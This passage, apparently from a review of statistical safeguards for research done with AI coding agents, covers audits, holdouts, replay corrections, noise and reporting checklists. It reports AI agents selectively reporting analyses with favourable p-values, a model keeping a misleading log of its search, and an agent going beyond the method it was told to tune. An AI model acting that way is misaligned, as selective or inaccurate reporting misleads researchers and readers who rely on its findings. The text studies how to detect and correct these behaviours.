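The reliability of a random audit depends on who defines the set of tests it draws from. Suppose an author runs 100 tests of a false claim, gets five passes, and then proposes a set of ten "reasonable" tests that includes all five. An editor who audits three of the ten and requires two passes will accept the claim half the time, instead of 0.7% of the time. Sekeres describes such an audit as selected evidence at a higher level.

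The editor also has to keep the draw unpredictable. If the editor always ran the more informative tests, authors would choose claims that happen to pass them.

As with checks chosen by authors, bias and correlation between the tests both weaken the evidence. If false claims pass 23.4% of the time, as in Bruns and Ioannidis's malaria example, passing all three tests raises the probability that a claim is true only to 88%.

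### Held-back data

A data owner can instead split the records at random, let the analyst explore one part and keep the rest as a holdout. The analyst may try 1,000 specifications on the first part but must choose one before anyone runs it on the holdout. The holdout had no influence on the choice, so a p-value calculated from it has its usual meaning. The main disadvantage is lower power. A test with 80% power on the full dataset has about 51% on half of it.

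A holdout of this kind works only once. If the first specification fails, each new one the analyst tests on the same data adds to the risk of a false positive.

An analyst who learns from each score can do even more damage. Suppose the holdout contains 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes that nobody can predict. The analyst submits 100 sets of random guesses and sees each score. The best set will get about 54% right. But the analyst can reverse the guesses in every set that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote among all 100. The vote will be right about 60% of the time on the holdout, far more than chance would normally produce, but only 50% of the time on new data.

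Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout in 2015 to deal with this. The analyst sends each question to a program, which calculates the answer on both the exploration data and the holdout data. If the answers are close, the program returns the one from the exploration data, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added.

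In the guessing example, most of the 100 scores would differ between the exploration data and the holdout by no more than chance, so the analyst would learn almost nothing about the holdout. The majority vote would score about 60% on the exploration data and 50% on the holdout, and the program would report roughly 50%.

A reusable holdout can answer a great many questions, but each large gap between results on the holdout and results on the analyst's own data uses up part of a fixed allowance. Once the allowance is gone, the analyst needs fresh data. A reusable holdout also can't protect a survey that the analyst can download in full.

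*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) combined a single-use holdout with a log of everything an agent tried. The agent could edit only one script. A separate program that the agent was not allowed to change scored each version, and the log recorded the score and whether the agent kept the change.

The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into a more accurate one. A simple average of the forecasts is notoriously hard to beat. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, made 661 attempts in three runs, using data up to 2016. After the search ended, Shin assembled data from 2017 to 2025 and scored the final method from each run on it once. The table compares each method's typical error with that of the simple average.

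| Run | Attempts | Error on search data | Error on holdout | Holdout without 2020 | p-value on full holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% lower | 5% lower | 14% lower | 0.18 |
| 2 | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower | 26% lower | 0.13 |
| 3 | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher | 17% higher | 0.85 |

All three methods did well on the data the agent had searched, but on later data the third did worse than a simple average. The other two still beat the average, but neither improvement was statistically significant, and 36 quarters of data are enough to detect only a large one. Picking the best of the three runs is also a form of selection. If no method were really better than the average and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one doing as well as Run 2 would be about one in three.

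The log shows how the agent got there. Shin had told it to tune one particular method and not combine it with others, but had also encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. In every run, the agent eventually moved beyond the original method. Most of Run 2's advantage came from a correction the agent added for recent forecast errors. Without that correction, the error on the holdout was only 1% below that of the simple average.

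Shin warns that the holdout may not have been entirely new to the agent, because a language model can retain economic data from its training. This is a problem for any holdout made from published figures. A holdout also does not remove any bias in the specification.

### Replaying the agent

Unlike a human analyst, a coding agent can forget an analysis and do it again on different data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result, and to correct the p-value accordingly.

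Let *u* be the p-value the agent reported, and let *S* stand for the agent choosing that particular analysis. Imagine many datasets with no real effect, and let *P* be the p-value that the same analysis would give on each. A reader wants to know how often *P* would be as low as *u* among the datasets on which the agent chooses this analysis. By Bayes' theorem,

Pr(*P* ≤ *u* | *S*) = Pr(*P* ≤ *u*) × Pr(*S* | *P* ≤ *u*) / Pr(*S*).

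If the test is valid, Pr(*P* ≤ *u*) is simply *u*. The corrected p-value is therefore *u* multiplied by

λ = Pr(*S* | *P* ≤ *u*) / Pr(*S*),

which measures how much likelier the agent is to choose the analysis when the result looks at least this good. If the result makes no difference to the agent, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

The agent described earlier, which reports an analysis with probability 1 − *p*, provides a check. It reports half of all analyses and 97.5% of those with a p-value below 0.05, so λ is 0.975/0.5 = 1.95. Multiplying a reported p-value of 0.05 by λ gives 0.0975, which matches the false-positive rate found earlier.

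To estimate λ, let *c*₁ be the chance that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at most *u*, and *c*₀ the chance when it is higher. Then Pr(*S*) = *uc*₁ + (1 − *u*)*c*₀, and

corrected p-value = *uc*₁ / (*uc*₁ + (1 − *u*)*c*₀).

Gunsilius and colleagues estimate the two chances as follows:

1. They run the agent once on the full data and save its code and p-value.
2. They draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each, which takes very little time.
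3. They sort the subsamples into those with a p-value of *u* or lower and those with a higher one.
4. They run a fresh copy of the agent, with the original instructions, on a number of subsamples from each group.
5. They count how often it chooses the same statistical model and null hypothesis as the original run.

The subsamples have to look like genuine datasets, so none contains the same record twice. In early trials, agents noticed when the codebook gave the wrong sample size and spent time trying to explain the mismatch.

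In simulations, the correction removed nearly all the excess false positives. The agent was GPT-6-Luna, and the simulated trial was of the employment programme described earlier.

| Data | Datasets | Agent's p-value significant | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 99 | 98% | 5% |
| Three published studies, no effect | 102 | 97% | 6% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 99 | 100% | 49% |
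| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 99 | 100% | 88% |

The correction misses some real effects. A planned test of employment detected the smaller effect 79% of the time and the larger one 99% of the time, so researchers who know in advance what they want to test should test only that.

The method also needs many replays. The first row of the table used 640 for each dataset, and the others used 240. At $1.68 a run, the price in the persona study by Miao and colleagues, 640 replays would cost about $1,075. Even with that many replays, the agent rarely returned to its original choice in the first set of trials, doing so in 10% of replays with a favourable p-value and 0.3% of the others. In 19 of the 99 datasets it never returned to that choice, and the method treats the finding as not significant in such cases. The 5% rate therefore depends partly on this rule. With 99 datasets, the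 true rate could also be from about 2% to 11%.

### Two corrected findings

In the first application, GPT-6-Luna worked for the imaginary pro-immigration think tank. It had reported that support for helping the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123). Gunsilius and colleagues replayed it on 1,000 subsamples, each containing 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 subsamples with a favourable p-value (15.8%) and in 32 of the other 500 (6.4%). The corrected p-value is

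0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) = 0.030,

which makes λ about 2.42. The finding remained significant even after Gunsilius and colleagues allowed for the limited number of replays.

The m-value for the same finding was 0.23, so the finding was not unusual among the 811 analyses that agents tried on these data. The two measures capture different things, since a result can be typical of what other analysts would find and still have been reported because of its low p-value.

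The second application used Card and Krueger's restaurant data. GPT-6-Luna had found that the higher minimum wage raised employment by about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). It chose this analysis again in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, giving a λ of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. Here the allowance for limited replays did matter, because it put the upper bound at 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. λ was 1.8 and 2.0 for two stronger OpenAI models, and almost exactly 1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which declined to pick the most striking result.

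### What the replay correction assumes

The correction is valid only under several conditions:

- **The original test is sound.** If the specification is biased, the corrected p-value is too.
- **The agent describes its work accurately.** Otherwise the researchers can't tell whether two runs chose the same analysis.
- **Selection works the same way in small and large samples.** The replays measure λ on subsamples and apply it to the full data.
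- **The agent returns to its analysis reasonably often.** A request to "find me something interesting" may produce a different analysis every time.
- **The sampled units are independent.** People or whole countries may qualify, but the method doesn't yet cover time series or neighbouring regions.

The third condition is the hardest to check. The mathematical guarantee applies when the subsamples are a very small share of the data, but in the two applications they contained more than a third of it. In the think-tank example, 13 of 20 reruns (65%) on the full data chose the original analysis, compared with at most 16% of replays on subsamples. The correction needs only the ratio of the rates to be stable, but such a large change in the rates makes that less certain.

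Gunsilius and colleagues also exclude anything a person does in response to the results. They assume the user writes the instructions without looking at the data and never revises them. Someone who tries ten prompts, or runs the agent ten times and keeps one report, adds a selection step that the replays don't repeat. If a program made that choice, researchers could in principle replay the program as well, with ten times as many runs. They can't replay a person, so the method does not cover the way many people use these agents.

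### Shuffled data and planted noise

Researchers can also test an agent on data for which they already know the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent answered each question 100 times on the real data and 100 times on a version with every column shuffled separately, which destroys any relationship between the variables.

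In both versions, they also made changes that they thought should not affect a competent analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced or mixed up the column names, or told the agent that they believed the answer was yes or no. They then applied two checks:

- **Yes check.** The average answer on the real data must be significantly above 50.
- **Overlap check.** The answers on real and shuffled data must be clearly different. If *f* and *g* are the two distributions of answers, the overlap is ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*, where 0 means they are completely separate and 1 means they are identical. The limit was 0.2.

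Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, about student-teacher ratios, passed the first but failed the second, which shows why the second check is useful. The agent's average answer was 55.8, a weak yes, but the overlap with its answers on shuffled data was 0.28. A dataset on mortgage lending had a lower average of 53.5 but an overlap of only 0.10, so it passed both.

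Six of the 11 datasets failed at least one check, but in five of those six the agent usually answered no anyway, so the failures are less serious than they sound. It is more worrying that a single run could give a yes for any of the 11. Even on shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it ran several tests and relied on the lowest p-value. Asking the agent how stable a conclusion was did not help much, because its predictions correlated only weakly with the results of other runs (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data).

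These checks would not detect confounding. If two variables are related only because a third influences both, shuffling removes that relationship too, and the agent's mistaken "yes" would pass both checks. The checks also assess the agent's answers as a group, so they don't stop someone from publishing the most convenient run.

A data owner can also alter the data to catch people who search for patterns. *Screening p-Hackers* (Echenique and He, 2021) proposes adding random errors to a dataset before releasing it and keeping the original to check findings. The US Census Bureau already adds noise to some of its data to protect privacy.

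In their model, the dataset records a yes-or-no outcome for *N* people, along with a vast number of yes-or-no variables. One variable is the true cause and always matches the outcome. Before release, the owner flips each entry for these variables with probability *q*. A researcher with no theory looks for any variable that matches the outcome perfectly in the released data. For each person, the chance that the original entry also matched is 1 − *q*, so the finding survives a check against the original with probability

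(1 − *q*)^*N*.

With 100 people and 1% noise, 36.6% of perfect matches (0.99¹⁰⁰) would exist without the noise. The other 63.4% are bait, patterns that exist only because of the noise.

Noise hardly affects a researcher whose theory has narrowed the possibilities to two variables. In the model, the wrong variable always has the opposite value to the outcome, so noise would mislead this researcher only if it flipped about half of all the entries for the two variables.

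That assumption makes the noise look less harmful than it would be in practice. If half of researchers have no theory and the data cover 100 people, Echenique and He's formula gives an optimal noise level of about 26%. Flipping 26% of the entries in an evenly split variable roughly halves its correlation with everything else, so a study of a modest effect would need about four times as many people. Echenique and He found that some noise can still help when the wrong theory is harder to rule out, but only if enough researchers are fishing for results.

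The bait also loses its effect if people can try again. Someone who submits five different perfect matches from the example above has about a 90% chance that at least one will survive. Releasing the data repeatedly causes a similar problem. Echenique and He modelled an owner who republishes a dataset each month with new noise. Searchers could combine the versions, and the owner eventually did better to stop adding noise.

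Planted noise is easier to use than a holdout when records depend on one another, as in a social network or a time series, because nobody has to decide which records to withhold.

### Experiments designed to refute a claim

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should spend their effort trying to disprove a claim. They contrast data analysis with programming, where running the code quickly exposes many mistakes. Each new analysis of a fixed dataset can add another plausible story, and only new measurements can rule stories out.

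They demonstrated the problem with data from the American health survey NHANES. Two agents running GPT-5.2-Codex analysed the relationship between vitamin D and depression. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms, and the other to find no relationship. The first agent estimated a fall of 0.045 points on a 27-point depression scale for an increase of 10 nanomoles per litre in vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second a rise of 0.005 points (p = 0.855).

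The two estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak call the conclusions conflicting. The second agent's confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect. Much of the difference also came from the instructions, which told one agent to use the survey weights and adjust for about seven characteristics, and the other to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex. The example still shows how easily someone could present either report as the answer.

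Fa and Culjak propose that authors publish each claim together with their best attempts to refute it, and that journals ask reviewers to use agents to attack the main result. They did not test either idea, but they cite POPPER, a 2025 system in which agents design a series of tests that could disprove a hypothesis. POPPER expresses the evidence from each test as an e-value, a number that averages no more than 1 if there is no effect. It can multiply the e-values as it runs more tests. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the system can keep testing without inflating the false-positive rate. In a comparison, POPPER performed about as well as bioinformaticians with PhD-level training and took much less time.

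An author who controls the attempted refutations can choose weak ones or leave out those that succeed, so the attempts are more informative if someone else makes them. POPPER also works only with existing data, and Fa and Culjak want to extend the approach to new experiments. For vitamin D, researchers could randomly assign people to take supplements or a placebo and later compare their symptoms. Unlike the other safeguards, such a trial would address both confounding and selection. But it could take years, and nobody can run one on a past event.

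### Logs and reporting checklists

Most of these safeguards work better if readers know what the agent did. *ACORN* (Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026) provides a checklist for research that uses AI agents. The first version has 17 core and five optional items in seven sections. These cover the agent and its settings, the instructions it received, its role in the research, the decisions on which the human agreed or disagreed with it, checks of its output, the code and materials, and data protection. The section on checks also covers preregistration and analytic flexibility.

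The agent drafts the form from its conversation history, and the researchers correct and approve it. This keeps their work to a minimum, which matters because many authors don't report their use of AI even when journals require it. The completed form is machine-readable, so other researchers could compare practices across many papers.

The agent's draft may repeat its misunderstandings, such as those in GPT-6-Luna's misleading log of its search for the think tank. The conversation history covers only the sessions the researcher kept. Someone who ran the agent 20 times and deleted 19 conversations could complete the checklist accurately for the remaining one. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek leave final responsibility with the human authors. Nobody has yet tested whether the checklist changes what authors report.

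Shin's log is harder to manipulate because a fixed program produced each score and version-control software saved the code behind it. But the public archive contains only the score tables and final scripts, so outsiders can't recompute every attempt. A log would be more convincing if the data owner kept it, for example by requiring all analyses to run on its own server.

The table compares the safeguards.

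| Safeguard | What it requires | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A set of tests fixed before the results | A few extra tests per paper | A set the author shaped; bias shared by the tests |
| Single-use holdout | Data the analyst can't reach | Lower power | Repeated attempts; bias |
| Replay correction | One fixed prompt and access to the same agent | Hundreds of agent runs; lower power | Human choices; bias |
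| Sanity checks | Access to the agent and the data | About 200 agent runs per question | Confounding; a person choosing among runs |
| Planted noise | An owner who keeps the original data | Less accurate data for everyone | Repeated submissions |
| New experiment | A treatment that researchers can assign | Money and often years | Effects of past events |
| Log and checklist | Complete and honest records | Little extra work | Anything done outside the log |

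Holdouts and planted noise have to be in place before the data are released. For a survey that has been public for years, an editor can still order a random audit, and researchers can replay an agent that worked from a single prompt. If a person chose among the agent's reports, the audit is the better option because it doesn't depend on how the author arrived at the claim, provided someone else defines the tests.
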